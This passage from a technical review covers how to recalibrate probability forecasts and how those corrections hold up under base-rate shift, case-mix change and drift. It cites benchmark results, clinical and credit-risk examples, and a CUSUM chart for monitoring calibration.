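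In the Bayesian methods, the likelihood has one factor per past case, and every factor uses the same calibration map. The posterior therefore narrows around a single map, and its width reflects only how limited the data are. If 600 of 1,000 forecasts of 80% came true, the posterior under the Beta(8, 2) prior puts 95% of its probability between 57% and 63%. If the frequency has since drifted to 50%, it is far outside that interval. The assumption of a fixed frequency follows from treating events as exchangeable, which means believing that their order doesn't matter. Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who believes this about an endless series of yes-or-no events must treat them as independent draws with one fixed, unknown frequency.

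### Dependence is a different problem

Serial dependence, such as a run of similar weather errors, violates independence but does not make the data nonstationary. Unlike drift, it leaves the frequency being estimated unchanged, so more data still improve the estimate. If the correlation between errors k days apart is ρᵏ, then n cases estimate a frequency about as precisely as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, 900 days are equivalent to 100 independent days. A frequency near 50% then has a standard error of 5 points instead of 1.7, but 90,000 days would reduce it to 0.5.

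Even with stationary data, a correction can be wrong for long periods. Suppose that 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time in one weather pattern and 60% in another, and that the patterns alternate every few months. A correction fitted to both patterns changes 80% to 70%, which is correct on average over many years but off by 10 points every day. Graziani and colleagues call the PIT distribution they fit "climatological" because it averages over past conditions and does not depend on present ones.

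Dependence is hard to tell from drift in a short record. Suppose events forecast at 80% happened 120 times out of 200 in the first half and 100 times out of 200 in the second. If the cases are independent, the drop is two standard errors, which suggests drift. If dependence means each half carries only as much information as 50 independent cases, the drop is one standard error, and chance often produces a drop that large.

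### Base-rate shift

In a base-rate shift, the event becomes more or less common, while the forecasts given to events keep their distribution and so do the forecasts given to non-events. Machine-learning researchers call it label shift or prior probability shift. The likelihood ratios then stay fixed, so the simple log-odds shift from the diabetes example is exact:

logit m_T(p) = logit m(p) + logit π_T − logit π,

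where π is the old base rate and π_T the new one. If the base rate rises from 10% to 20%, the prior odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. A calibrated 30% has odds of 3/7, which become 0.96, or 49%.

| Calibrated at a base rate of 10% | Calibrated at a base rate of 20% | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 10% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 49% | 60% |
| 50% | 69% | 100% |
| 80% | 90% | 160% |

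Doubling every forecast instead of using the odds formula would turn any forecast above 50% into a probability above 100%. According to *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025), this is one reason banks like the formula when they adjust their estimates of which borrowers will default.

A base-rate shift is most plausible when the event causes the data used to make the forecast. A disease produces much the same symptoms in an outbreak as at other times, so a diagnostic model is used on the same kinds of patients in different proportions. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, concludes that such a model keeps its discrimination, the ability to rank events above non-events, but loses its calibration. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen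 event got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, which does not depend on how common events are.

With recent outcomes, the correction needs only one number, and 400 cases are enough to estimate a base rate of 20% to within about 4 points. If outcomes arrive late or never, the new forecasts themselves can reveal the base rate. Suppose a forecaster gives a high forecast before 60% of events and 10% of non-events, and a low forecast otherwise. At a base rate of 10%, 15% of the forecasts are high, and the calibrated values are 40% for a high forecast and 4.7% for a low one. If 20% of the forecasts are now high, the new base rate solves

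0.6π_T + 0.1(1 − π_T) = 0.2,

which gives π_T = 20%. The high forecast should now be 60% and the low one 10%.

A method that Saerens and others published in 2002 uses the exact value of every forecast, without sorting them into high and low. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, describe its steps:

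1. Take the old base rate as the first estimate of the new one.
2. Correct every new forecast with the odds formula, using the current estimate.
3. Average the corrected forecasts and make that the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the example, the estimates run 11.8%, 13.4%, 14.7% and so on up to 20%. The procedure maximises the likelihood of the new forecasts,

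Σ log [ (π_T/π) mₖ + ((1 − π_T)/(1 − π)) (1 − mₖ) ],

where mₖ is the calibrated value of forecast k under the old base rate. Each term is the logarithm of a linear function of π_T, so the sum is concave and the procedure cannot get stuck at a false peak.

The forecasts must first be calibrated for the old base rate. Alexandari and colleagues tested several ways to do this on image datasets, including eye scans of people with diabetes. Corrections that changed only the spread of the forecasts left their averages wrong. Corrections that also included an intercept worked best, which for yes-or-no events means Platt scaling. They advise setting the old base rate to the average calibrated forecast in the calibration set instead of the observed frequency. If the two differ, the procedure finds a shift even when nothing has changed. With these precautions, the procedure beat two newer methods that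 rely on counts of past errors. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) proposes a method for several categories that uses only each case's most probable category and so tolerates poorer calibration. It was more accurate than the 2002 method on two standard image datasets.

All these estimates are valid only if the drift is a base-rate shift, which the forecasts alone cannot confirm. In the example, high forecasts rose from 15% to 20% of the total. If a base-rate shift caused the rise, the right value for a high forecast is now 60%. But the rise could also have happened because more high-risk cases are arriving, while a high forecast still means 40%. In that case, the base rate is 11.8% and nothing needs correcting.

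Moreo (2025) proves in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* that recalibrating forecasts without outcomes is exactly as hard as estimating base rates without them. If a method could estimate the event frequency in any group of new cases without outcomes, applying it to the cases with a forecast of 60% would give the corrected forecast for those cases. Conversely, the average of calibrated forecasts is the base rate. Both tasks need an assumption about the kind of drift, whatever the method.

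### Change of case mix

The cases can also change while the risk of each kind of case stays the same. Suppose that forecasts of 60% cover two groups, one in which the event happens 50% of the time and one in which it happens 70% of the time. If the groups are equally large, the forecast is calibrated. If the mix moves to 20% and 80%, the right answer becomes

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70% = 66%.

Nobody's risk has changed, and neither has the forecaster's method, but forecasts of 60% are now 6 points too low.

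Van Amsterdam argues that this kind of change is typical of prognosis, where the patient's characteristics help cause the outcome. A heart clinic sees older and sicker patients than a family doctor does, but two patients with the same risk factors may face the same risk in either place. Van Amsterdam proves that a calibrated model then stays calibrated, although its discrimination changes. The proof requires strict calibration, meaning that the forecast equals the true risk for every combination of characteristics the model uses. The 60% forecasts above were calibrated only on average over the two groups, so they lose calibration when the mix changes.

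Van Amsterdam tested the claim about discrimination using 1,170 studies that evaluated 342 cardiovascular disease models on new patients. The variance of the relative change in AUC was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1), though only 16 of the studies evaluated diagnostic models. Van Amsterdam could not test the claim that calibration is more stable in prognosis, because the data contained no measure of calibration.

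A user can correct for a change in case mix without new outcomes if the record shows each case's group. The user weights each past case by its group's new share divided by its old share. In the example, the weights are 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the weighted event frequency among the old cases is 66%. For cases with many characteristics, Moreo describes a 2020 method by Park and others that trains a classifier to tell new cases from old ones and derives the weights from its forecasts. Weighting cannot help if the groups differ in something nobody recorded, or if the new cases include a kind that never appeared in the calibration set. A user who can see the groups would do better to forecast 50% for one and 70% for the other, which also improves resolution.

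### Change in the relation itself

Finally, the risk for the same kind of case may change. For example, a hospital's model might accurately give half of its patients a 20% risk of death and the other half 60%. A new drug then cuts deaths among the high-risk patients to 30% and does nothing for the others. The model computes its forecasts from the same patient characteristics as before, so the forecasts stay the same and only outcomes can reveal the change. If the drug instead cut deaths in the high-risk group to 15%, the recalibration map would have to fall as the forecast rises, which neither isotonic regression nor Platt scaling with a positive slope allows.

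The new base rate alone does not determine the corrected risks either. In the first version of the example, the overall death rate falls from 40% to 25%. Corrected risks of 20% and 30% average 25%, but so do 5% and 45%. The odds formula gives 11% and 43%, which average 27% rather than 25%, suggesting that this is not a pure base-rate shift.

Tasche studied the same problem in lending, where a bank may have an estimate of how many borrowers will default but not know which. In an example with 17 rating grades, the default rate rose from 1% to 5%, and the mix of grades changed in a way that no base-rate shift could have produced. The odds formula gave an average default risk of 6.0% instead of 5%. The corrected forecasts also implied an AUC of 0.930, up from 0.802, although a base-rate shift would have left the AUC unchanged. Tasche prefers maps chosen to match both the new default rate and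 the old AUC. These give a usable answer but assume that the model still ranks borrowers as well as it did, which can be confirmed only once defaults are observed.

Recalibrating on new outcomes does not require knowing what changed, but ignoring the cause is risky. *Against reflexive recalibration* (2025) criticises adjustments made without asking why a model went wrong. One of its examples is the Framingham model of heart disease, developed on mostly white Americans of European descent. The model overestimated the risk for Japanese American men, among others, and underestimated it for Indigenous Australians. In both cases researchers replaced the average risk factors and the disease rate with local figures. This changes the overall level of risk but not the effect of each risk factor, so it cannot fix a model in which those effects are wrong.

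### When errors are more stable than events

Graziani and colleagues, writing about El Niño, raised the hope that a forecaster's errors change less than the events do. In some cases this hope is justified. Suppose forecasters know the true chance q of each event but hedge, stating odds equal to the square root of the true odds. Then logit p = ½ logit q, and the right map is logit m(p) = 2 logit p for every q, so the correction stays the same even if the event goes from rare to common.

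This works because the forecasters notice the change and include it in their forecasts. If they ignored a rise in the base rate, the map would have to correct for all of it. Random error in the forecasts also weakens the argument. A 90% forecast is more likely to be a mistake for a very rare event than for a common one, so the best correction again depends on the base rate. The forecaster must also stay the same. In their study of El Niño, Graziani and colleagues used only 5 of the 15 available climate models because the others had not run in the same form throughout the 35 years.

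Sometimes the errors vary in a way that repeats. Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, observe that some flu forecasters expect too little change from one week to the next. These forecasters' PIT values are too high while an epidemic grows and too low once it has peaked. A single correction cannot remove both errors, so Rumack and colleagues correct each forecast using PIT values from other seasons, within three weeks of the same point in the season. This assumes that seasons are alike, but allows the weeks within a season to differ.

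They tested it on 27 forecasters of flu in the United States over nine seasons, using a blend of a flexible correction, a two-parameter one and no correction. The log score improved for almost all of the forecasters on forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and for about three quarters of them on the season's start and peak. The errors evidently recurred from season to season, even though the epidemics differed. But they corrected each season using data from all the others, including later seasons that a forecaster working in real time wouldn't have. If the errors were drifting slowly, this test would make the correction look better than it would have been in use.

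## How well does offline recalibration work when conditions are stable?

The cleanest test of a recalibration method draws the calibration and test cases from the same data set, so both have the same distribution. Machine-learning researchers have run thousands of these tests since 2005. Recalibration helps a great deal when the original forecasts are badly distorted, but when they are nearly right, it helps little and sometimes makes them worse.

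### The thousand-case rule

Boosting builds a forecaster from many decision trees, each of which concentrates on the cases earlier trees got wrong. The combined vote ranks cases well but rarely comes near 0 or 1, so the reliability diagram has an S shape. In *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012, first presented at a conference in 2005) recalibrated boosted trees on eight yes-or-no problems from fields such as medicine and particle physics. The average log score fell from 0.484 to 0.380 with Platt scaling and to 0.381 with isotonic regression, and the Brier score fell by about 13% with either method. The researchers kept the models from forecasting exactly 0 or 1, which prevented the infinite log-score penalties that isotonic regression can otherwise incur.

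They then varied the size of the calibration set from 32 to 8,192 cases, doubling it each time and running ten trials per problem. Both methods improved on the raw forecasts even with very small sets, but Platt scaling did better than isotonic regression below about 2,000 cases. Its formula suited the S-shaped distortion, and it included a guard against overfitting that the isotonic fits lacked. The guard replaces the outcomes 1 and 0 with (N₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) and 1/(N₀ + 2), where N₁ and N₀ count the events and non-events. With nine of each, the curve is fitted to targets of 91% and 9% instead of 100% and 0%.

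The two researchers also compared ten kinds of forecaster, using 1,000 calibration cases for each. Boosted trees had poor raw scores but gave the best forecasts after correction. Neural networks and bagged trees, which average many trees trained on random resamples, were already well calibrated. Recalibration hardly changed the bagged trees and slightly harmed the networks. For several methods whose errors did not follow an S-shaped curve, including single decision trees and naive Bayes, isotonic regression was somewhat better than Platt scaling even with 1,000 cases.

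According to *Probability calibration*, a page in the manual of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, isotonic regression does as well as Platt scaling or better once there are more than about 1,000 cases. The manual attributes this rule of thumb to another 2005 paper by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana. The figure for boosted trees was 2,000, which suggests that the threshold depends on how well Platt's formula fits the forecaster's errors.

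### Bayesian methods against the rest

The Bayesian methods also did well in comparisons chosen by the researchers who developed them. Naeini and colleagues reported that BBQ, which averages over many binnings, was accurate on both real and simulated data. Allikivi and Kull found that their Bayesian version of isotonic regression gave better-calibrated probabilities, on average, than both ordinary isotonic regression and the method that averages near-isotonic maps.

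BBQ has since done poorly in a much larger independent test. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, each pairing one data set with one trained model. For yes-or-no events, it used 832 experiments with established models on tables of data, 314 with newer models on such tables, and 13 with image classifiers. The table shows average improvements over the uncorrected forecasts, multiplied by 100, so a negative number means the correction made the forecasts worse.

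| Method | Brier, established models | Brier, newer models | Brier, images | Log score, established models | ECE, established models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.36 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 1.27 | 0.92 |
| Beta calibration | 0.34 | 0.25 | 3.17 | 1.22 | 0.97 |
| Platt scaling | 0.30 | 0.25 | 3.39 | 1.11 | 0.75 |
| Interpolated isotonic regression | 0.30 | 0.21 | 2.60 | −16.19 | 1.10 |
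| Venn–Abers prediction | 0.28 | 0.16 | 3.48 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.23 | 0.15 | 3.02 | −16.22 | 1.81 |
| BBQ | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 2.42 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −0.44 | −0.30 | 2.60 | −12.52 | 2.44 |

Quadratic scaling is Platt scaling with an added term for the square of the logit. BBQ ranked 15th on the Brier score in both sets of tabular experiments, out of 20 entries including the uncorrected forecasts, but second on expected calibration error (ECE). Much of its early reputation came from measures like ECE, which Berta and colleagues argue favour methods that sort forecasts into bins. As in Resin's smaller test on images, histogram binning looked best on calibration error and worst on the Brier score. The version with equal counts in each bin improved ECE the most on the established models and worsened the Brier score the most.

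Isotonic regression has also fallen in the rankings. It still improved the Brier score, but smooth methods with two or three parameters did better on tabular data. Interpolating between its steps again closed part of the gap but did not improve the log score, because the false certainty at the ends of the probability scale remained. Venn–Abers prediction removed that false certainty and had one of the best log scores. Neither this benchmark nor the other large one of 2026 included Allikivi and Kull's method, so its advantage over isotonic regression has not been independently confirmed in a benchmark of this size.

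The gains on tabular data are tiny. On the established models, quadratic scaling improved the Brier score by 0.0036, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 0.0039. To judge consistency, Berta and colleagues counted how often each method beat the others, including the uncorrected forecasts as one of the methods. On the established models, the best methods won about 60% of their comparisons and the uncorrected forecasts about 50%. On the newer models, the best three won more than 70%. On images, the uncorrected forecasts won less than 20%, so almost any reasonable correction was better than none, though these results come from only three data sets.

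Converting the stated probabilities to logits before fitting Platt's curve mattered more than most choices of method. It gained 0.30 on the established models and 0.25 on the newer ones, compared with 0.16 and 0.05 when the probabilities went straight into the curve, as they do in scikit-learn.

This may help explain a disagreement with *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), which tested five corrections on 21 classifiers, using yes-or-no problems from the same collection that supplied the newer models. Venn–Abers prediction reduced the log score by 14.2% on average, beta calibration by 13.7% and Platt scaling by 9.8%, while isotonic regression slightly worsened it. Beta calibration helped in 67% of cases and Platt scaling in just under 50%. The gap between these two methods could come from a weaker version of Platt scaling, since beta calibration includes the logit form of Platt scaling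 as a special case and the two tied in the other benchmark. The two studies also average differently. An average percentage change gives great weight to a few models with very poor initial scores, so Platt scaling could help on average while not helping in about half of cases.

Holding back a calibration set leaves fewer cases for training. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, three of the strongest models, including the boosting program CatBoost, had better log scores without any correction than with one. The study's results don't show how much of the difference came from the correction and how much from the smaller training set, but a user who has to give up training data is affected by both.

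Flexible methods fail more badly when there are many possible outcomes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, correcting each category separately by isotonic regression worsened the Brier score by 0.0146. Temperature scaling, which is Platt scaling without an intercept and uses one parameter for all the categories, improved it by 0.0032. But methods with many parameters can still do well. On smaller image problems, structured matrix scaling did best and plain matrix scaling did worst, although they had the same number of parameters. Unlike the plain version, the structured one penalises large corrections, more strongly when data are scarce, much as a Bayesian prior does.

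### Correcting a clinical model or refitting it

In medicine, the usual alternative to recalibration is to refit the whole model to local patients. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, compared the two on a model for women with a positive pregnancy test whose pregnancy did not show on an ultrasound scan. The model uses two measurements of a pregnancy hormone to estimate the probabilities of a failed pregnancy, a normal one, and an ectopic one, which grows outside the womb and can be dangerous. Its designers had only 197 patients, 12 with ectopic pregnancies, so its forecasts were too extreme.

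Van Calster and colleagues corrected the model using data from 1,422 later patients at the same hospital and, separately, from 873 patients at another. They tested each corrected version on the population that supplied its calibration set, and used 500 resamples to remove the optimistic bias from scoring a correction on the data used to fit it. Logistic recalibration (the medical name for Platt scaling) needs two parameters for a yes-or-no event and six for three outcomes.

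| Update | Parameters | Brier score, same hospital | Brier score, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.172 | 0.286 |
| New intercepts only | 2 | 0.165 | 0.278 |
| Logistic recalibration | 6 | 0.158 | 0.267 |
| Refit of every coefficient | 8 | 0.157 | 0.266 |
| Refit with another hormone added | 10 | 0.150 | 0.262 |

Logistic recalibration achieved about 95% of the refit's improvement. Adjusting only the intercepts achieved less than half, because it could not make extreme forecasts more moderate. Adding a second hormone, progesterone, helped more than refitting the old coefficients, because it provided new information.

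The refit was still better by a statistical test, with a p-value below 0.0001 at both hospitals, but recalibration achieved 92% of the refit's gain in log score at the first hospital and 89% at the second, measured on the patients used for fitting. This comparison also favors the refit, because the model has so few variables that refitting estimates only two more parameters than recalibrating. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 10 patients in the rarest outcome group for each coefficient, and preferably 20. With six coefficients besides the intercepts, that means 60 to 120 patients, and the two hospitals had 128 and 126 ectopic pregnancies. The diabetes study by Cardoso and colleagues had only seven cases, far fewer than this guideline recommends.

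### Individuals and crowds

People who forecast political events leave much shorter records than a hospital does, and their errors differ from person to person. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014) tried several ways of correcting and combining volunteers' forecasts of geopolitical events. All the methods used the two-parameter map of Platt scaling, but they differed in whether they corrected each person's forecast or only the average, and in whether they averaged probabilities or logits.

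Among the models that applied the same correction to everyone, the best corrected each forecast first and then averaged the logits. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than that of the plain average, and it did better on 86% of the questions. A hierarchical Bayesian version gave each person a separate intercept and slope but drew them from a common distribution, which pulls the estimates for people with short records towards those of the group. It improved the Brier score by 28.2% and did better on 85% of the questions, so modelling individual differences added little to the benefit of a shared correction.

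An average of forecasts needs correcting even if every individual is well calibrated. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averages tend to lie too close to 50%. One reason is noise near the ends of the scale. Suppose the right forecast is 95%, and half the crowd errs by 1.5 logits upwards and half by 1.5 downwards. The first half forecasts 99% and the second 81%, so the average is 90%. The errors are the same size in logits, but the downward error is larger on the probability scale because there is little room above 95%. Taking the median, or averaging the logits, largely avoids this effect.

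The other reason is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence. Suppose an event has even prior odds, and three people each have a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds. Each correctly forecasts 75%. Someone with all three pieces would multiply the odds by 27 and forecast 96%. The average of the three forecasts is 75%, whether one averages probabilities or logits, and a slope of b = 3 corrects it to 96%. If all three people had instead read the same newspaper article, 75% would be right and b should be 1.

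The right slope therefore depends on how much each member of the crowd knows that the others don't, and a recalibration map learned from one crowd may not suit another. The prediction markets Le studied only partly fit this account, because political prices were too close to 50% but late weather prices were too extreme.

### Language models as forecasters

Developers of forecasting systems built on language models have adopted the practice of making averages more extreme. The technical report on the AIA Forecaster (2025), which searches the news and combines several forecasts of the same event, lists statistical recalibration as one of the system's three core elements. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the system was as accurate as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. This result is for the whole system, so it does not show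 how much recalibration contributed.

A fixed correction copied from elsewhere can fail, as in the 2026 test described earlier, where a slope of √3 made a language model's forecasts slightly worse. One possible reason, based on Baron and colleagues' argument, is that ten runs of the same model that find the same articles share more information than ten people with separate knowledge, so their average needs less stretching. Estimating the slope from outcomes avoids relying on a borrowed value, but few questions resolve before developers replace the model. Old questions are plentiful, but the model's training data may have included the answers, which would make it look better calibrated than it is. Neither of the large 2026 benchmarks covers language models, which Berta and colleagues name as a subject for later work.

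### Choosing a method by sample size

We can work out roughly where the thousand-case rule comes from. If a forecaster is already calibrated and uses the whole scale evenly, any change from recalibration is an error. In large-sample theory, these errors raise the Brier score by an average of about 0.32/n for Platt scaling and 0.19/n^(2/3) for isotonic regression, where n is the number of calibration cases.

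| Calibration cases | Brier cost of Platt scaling | Brier cost of isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0032 | 0.0090 |
| 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0019 |
| 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 |

When its formula has the wrong shape, Platt scaling also has an error that more data does not reduce, equal to the mean squared gap between the best two-parameter map and the true one, so isotonic regression eventually catches up. If the typical gap is 5 percentage points, it catches up at about 500 cases. For a gap of 4 points it takes about 1,000 cases, for 3 points about 2,600, and for 2 points nearly 10,000. The published thresholds of 1,000 and 2,000 are consistent with Platt's curve being typically off by 3 or 4 points, and neither applies in general. Berta and colleagues do not break down their results by the size of the calibration set, so the best recent evidence cannot be used to refine these figures.

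With a hundred cases, the error introduced by fitting Platt scaling is about as large as the average gain in the tabular experiments, so correcting a good model on so little data may make it worse. A prior centred on no correction reduces this risk. Correcting a badly overconfident image classifier is still worthwhile with a hundred cases, because the gain there was about ten times as large.

With several hundred to a few thousand cases, the results favour Platt scaling on the logits or beta calibration, whose third parameter does little harm. With more cases, isotonic regression is a reasonable choice if the reliability diagram has a clear bend that neither formula can fit. Its Venn–Abers form is preferable if the forecasts will be judged by the log score. At any sample size, users can compare the corrected forecasts with the uncorrected ones by cross-validation on a proper score, and keep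 the uncorrected ones if they do better.

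## How badly does a fixed correction fail when the data drift, and how soon can one tell?

Researchers measure how drift affects a correction by fitting it on the earlier cases in a data set and testing it on the later ones, instead of splitting the cases at random. Few studies do this. In the largest recent one, a fixed correction still helped on average, but it lost nearly half the benefit it had under a random split.

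### Fitting on early data and testing on later data

In a well-known early test, Ovadia and others (2019) created the drift artificially. They recalibrated image classifiers on ordinary photographs, then tested them on photographs they had blurred or otherwise degraded by varying amounts. Temperature scaling worked well on undegraded photographs, but calibration got worse as the degradation increased. The averaged forecasts of several separately trained networks stayed better calibrated.

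The broadest evidence on real drift comes from *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), which covers 14 neural networks that can forecast a new series, such as electricity use, traffic or sales, without first training on it. The researchers used isotonic maps to correct the networks' quantile forecasts on 42 data sets. They fitted each map on the earliest 20% of the forecasts and tested it on the rest, then repeated this with a random 20%.

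| Effect of the isotonic correction | Fitted on the earliest 20% | Fitted on a random 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, all forecast steps pooled | −37% | −67% |
| Calibration error, computed for each step ahead and averaged | −19% | −35% |
| Pairs of network and data set that improved on the second measure | 62% | 80% |

Drift explains only part of the difference between the columns. A random split also puts calibration cases right next to test cases in time, so they share the same season and runs of errors. But 11 of the 42 data sets had only one forecast per series, so the researchers had to hold out whole series at random in both versions. Splitting by date therefore probably had a larger effect on the other 31 than the table suggests.

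The correction kept most of its benefit for networks with large errors, which persist from one period to the next. Sundial's 80% intervals, for example, contained the outcome only 40% of the time. For Sundial and three other poorly calibrated networks, the correction removed 51% to 62% of the pooled error when fitted on early data, compared with 76% to 83% with a random split. For seven better-calibrated networks, it removed only 9% to 24%, compared with 44% to 60%. Small errors evidently change more from period to period, so a correction fitted to them soon goes out of date.

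The choice of method hardly mattered. Platt scaling and a smoothed curve did about as well as isotonic regression, and picking the best method for each pair with hindsight would have improved 63% of the pairs instead of 62%. Some of the remaining error was unrelated to drift. One network's forecasts of hourly traffic speeds in Seattle were off by up to 38 percentage points at some times of day, but these errors cancelled out over the whole day. A single correction map cannot fix such errors, and applying one raised the average error per step on later data from 0.105 to 0.117.

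*Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (Debnath and Mia, 2026) offers only weak evidence that a fixed isotonic map can hold up for two years. Debnath and Mia fitted a map for electricity demand on the first half of 2021 and tested it on 2022 and 2023. On the grid of PJM, which serves part of the eastern United States, the corrected 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.4% of the time. But the uncorrected intervals had already done so 89.9% of the time, so the map had almost no error to correct. For the four other grids, the paper gives only corrected figures. The paper also counts the Texas winter storm of February 2021 as a test case, although the storm fell in the months used for fitting.

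### Clinical models over the years

EuroSCORE, a 1999 model that forecasts the risk of dying soon after heart surgery, is the main example of calibration drift in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021). Surgical results improved so fast that the model was soon outdated, but its successor, EuroSCORE II, did not appear until 2012. Jenkins and colleagues point out that doctors may have made wrong decisions in the meantime.

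They also note that if an event becomes steadily more common, a map fitted to five years of data is calibrated for the middle year. If the rise is one percentage point a year, the map's forecasts are 3 points too low in its first year of use and 7 points too low in its fifth.

Drift usually damages calibration more than ranking. Davis and others (2017) studied seven models that forecast sudden kidney injury in hospital patients. Over the nine years after the training data ended, the models ranked patients about as well as before but increasingly overestimated the risk. *Validation is not enough*, which followed several clinical systems after deployment, likewise found that calibration worsened earlier and more than ranking did. A hospital that checks only the area under the curve (AUC) would miss this, because the AUC measures only ranking.

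The kind of model matters too. A review, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, cites a study by Iwagami and others of hospital readmissions, in which the calibration slope on later patients stayed near 1 for logistic regression but was 0.88 to 0.93 for models built from decision trees. With a slope of 0.88 and no change in the intercept, a forecast of 90% should have been 87%. This error is small, and changes in the base rate can cause much larger ones.

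### A correction that needed the answers

In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on loans that the American lender LendingClub issued in 2013 and tested them on its loans from 2016. The default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked the later borrowers as accurately as the earlier ones, with an AUC between 0.62 and 0.66, but their expected calibration error (ECE) was 7 to 8 percentage points.

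Adding a single intercept then reduced the ECE by 64% to 93%, to between 0.5 and 2.9 points, which suggests that most of the error lay in the overall level of the forecasts. Shoeibi and colleagues chose the intercept so that the average forecast matched the default rate of the 2016 loans. This multiplied the odds of every forecast by about 1.6, which turns 10% into 15%. A lender could not have used this correction in 2016, because it relied on the outcomes of the loans it was correcting. The experiment does not show how well a correction based on 2014 or 2015 loans would have done.

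The Brier score is a poor guide here. It rose from about 0.13 to between 0.175 and 0.180, but nearly all of the increase came from the uncertainty term ȳ(1 − ȳ), which depends only on the default rate and rose from 0.132 to 0.179. Isolating the harm done by drift requires comparing corrected and uncorrected forecasts for the same period.

### Can drift make a map spoil the ranking?

In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) fitted an isotonic map on the training cases of a system that forecasts whether and when a case will end in success or failure. On later cases, the map lowered the area under the precision–recall curve by 0.009. This area measures how well the forecasts rank rare events above non-events. Wu attributes the drop to a base-rate shift between the two periods.

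A base-rate shift cannot explain this by itself. The areas before and after the correction come from the same test cases and depend only on the order of the forecasts. A non-decreasing map can change that order only by making ties, however wrong its probabilities are. Suppose three cases have forecasts of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the event happens in the first and third. The share of events among the cases so far is 1 out of 1 at the first event and 2 out of 3 at the second, which averages 0.83. Any strictly increasing map leaves this average unchanged, but a map that gives all three cases the same probability lowers it to 0.67.

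Fitting on training cases may have made the ties worse. A model that has partly memorised its training cases sorts them almost perfectly, so isotonic regression produces long steps at or near 0 and 1, and many later cases land on the same step. This is a conjecture, because Wu did not count the ties. The order could also have changed if Wu corrected parts of each forecast separately before combining them. The result does not measure calibration, which did need correcting. In one group of cases with forecasts of about 2%, the event happened 9% of the time. Wu did not try a map fitted on the cases just before the test period.

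### How many outcomes it takes to notice

Suppose that events forecast at 30% begin to happen 33% of the time. A user wants an 80% chance of noticing this with a test at the 5% level. The gap of 3 points must then cover 1.96 standard errors to pass the test and another 0.84 to pass it with 80% probability, so the number of outcomes needed is

n = (1.96 √(0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 √(0.33 × 0.67))² / 0.03² ≈ 1,860.

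| New frequency of events forecast at 30% | Outcomes needed | Brier cost of not correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1,860 | 0.0009 |
| 36% | 470 | 0.0036 |
| 40% | 170 | 0.0100 |
| 46% | 70 | 0.0256 |

Halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the number of outcomes needed to detect it. The table counts only forecasts of about 30%, so if they make up a tenth of all forecasts, detecting the change in the first row takes 18,600 forecasts in total. If every forecast is off in the same direction, the user can pool them and detect the change sooner. The changes that are hardest to detect also do the least harm. A drift of 3 points adds 0.0009 to the Brier score, which is a quarter of the average gain from the best method on established models in the large 2026 benchmark by Berta and colleagues.

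The calculation also assumes that the user tests only once. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of outcomes has a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and someone who keeps testing forever is certain to get one. Monitoring therefore needs methods designed for repeated checks.

### A control chart for calibration

Factories have used the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to detect small, lasting changes in a process since the statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, adapted it to calibration. Their chart needs only forecasts and outcomes, and works as follows:

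1. Choose a change worth detecting and write it as a two-parameter recalibration map g, the same map as in Platt scaling. For example, g might double the odds of every forecast.
2. After each outcome, compute W = log(probability of the outcome under g / probability under the stated forecast).
3. Update the running sum S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t), starting from zero.
4. Raise an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit.

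Doubling the odds of a 30% forecast gives 46%. The step W is then log(0.46/0.30) = 0.43 if the event happens and log(0.54/0.70) = −0.26 if it does not. While the forecast is still calibrated, the average step is −0.05, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Once the true odds are double the forecast odds, the average step is +0.06 and the sum climbs.

Franck and colleagues set the limit by simulation. At each step they draw 5,000 outcomes, assuming the forecasts are calibrated, and use them to update 5,000 simulated charts. They set the limit so that a fixed share of the charts exceeds it, and carry only the rest forward to the next step. This keeps the chance of a false alarm the same at every step, even when the forecasts vary from case to case.

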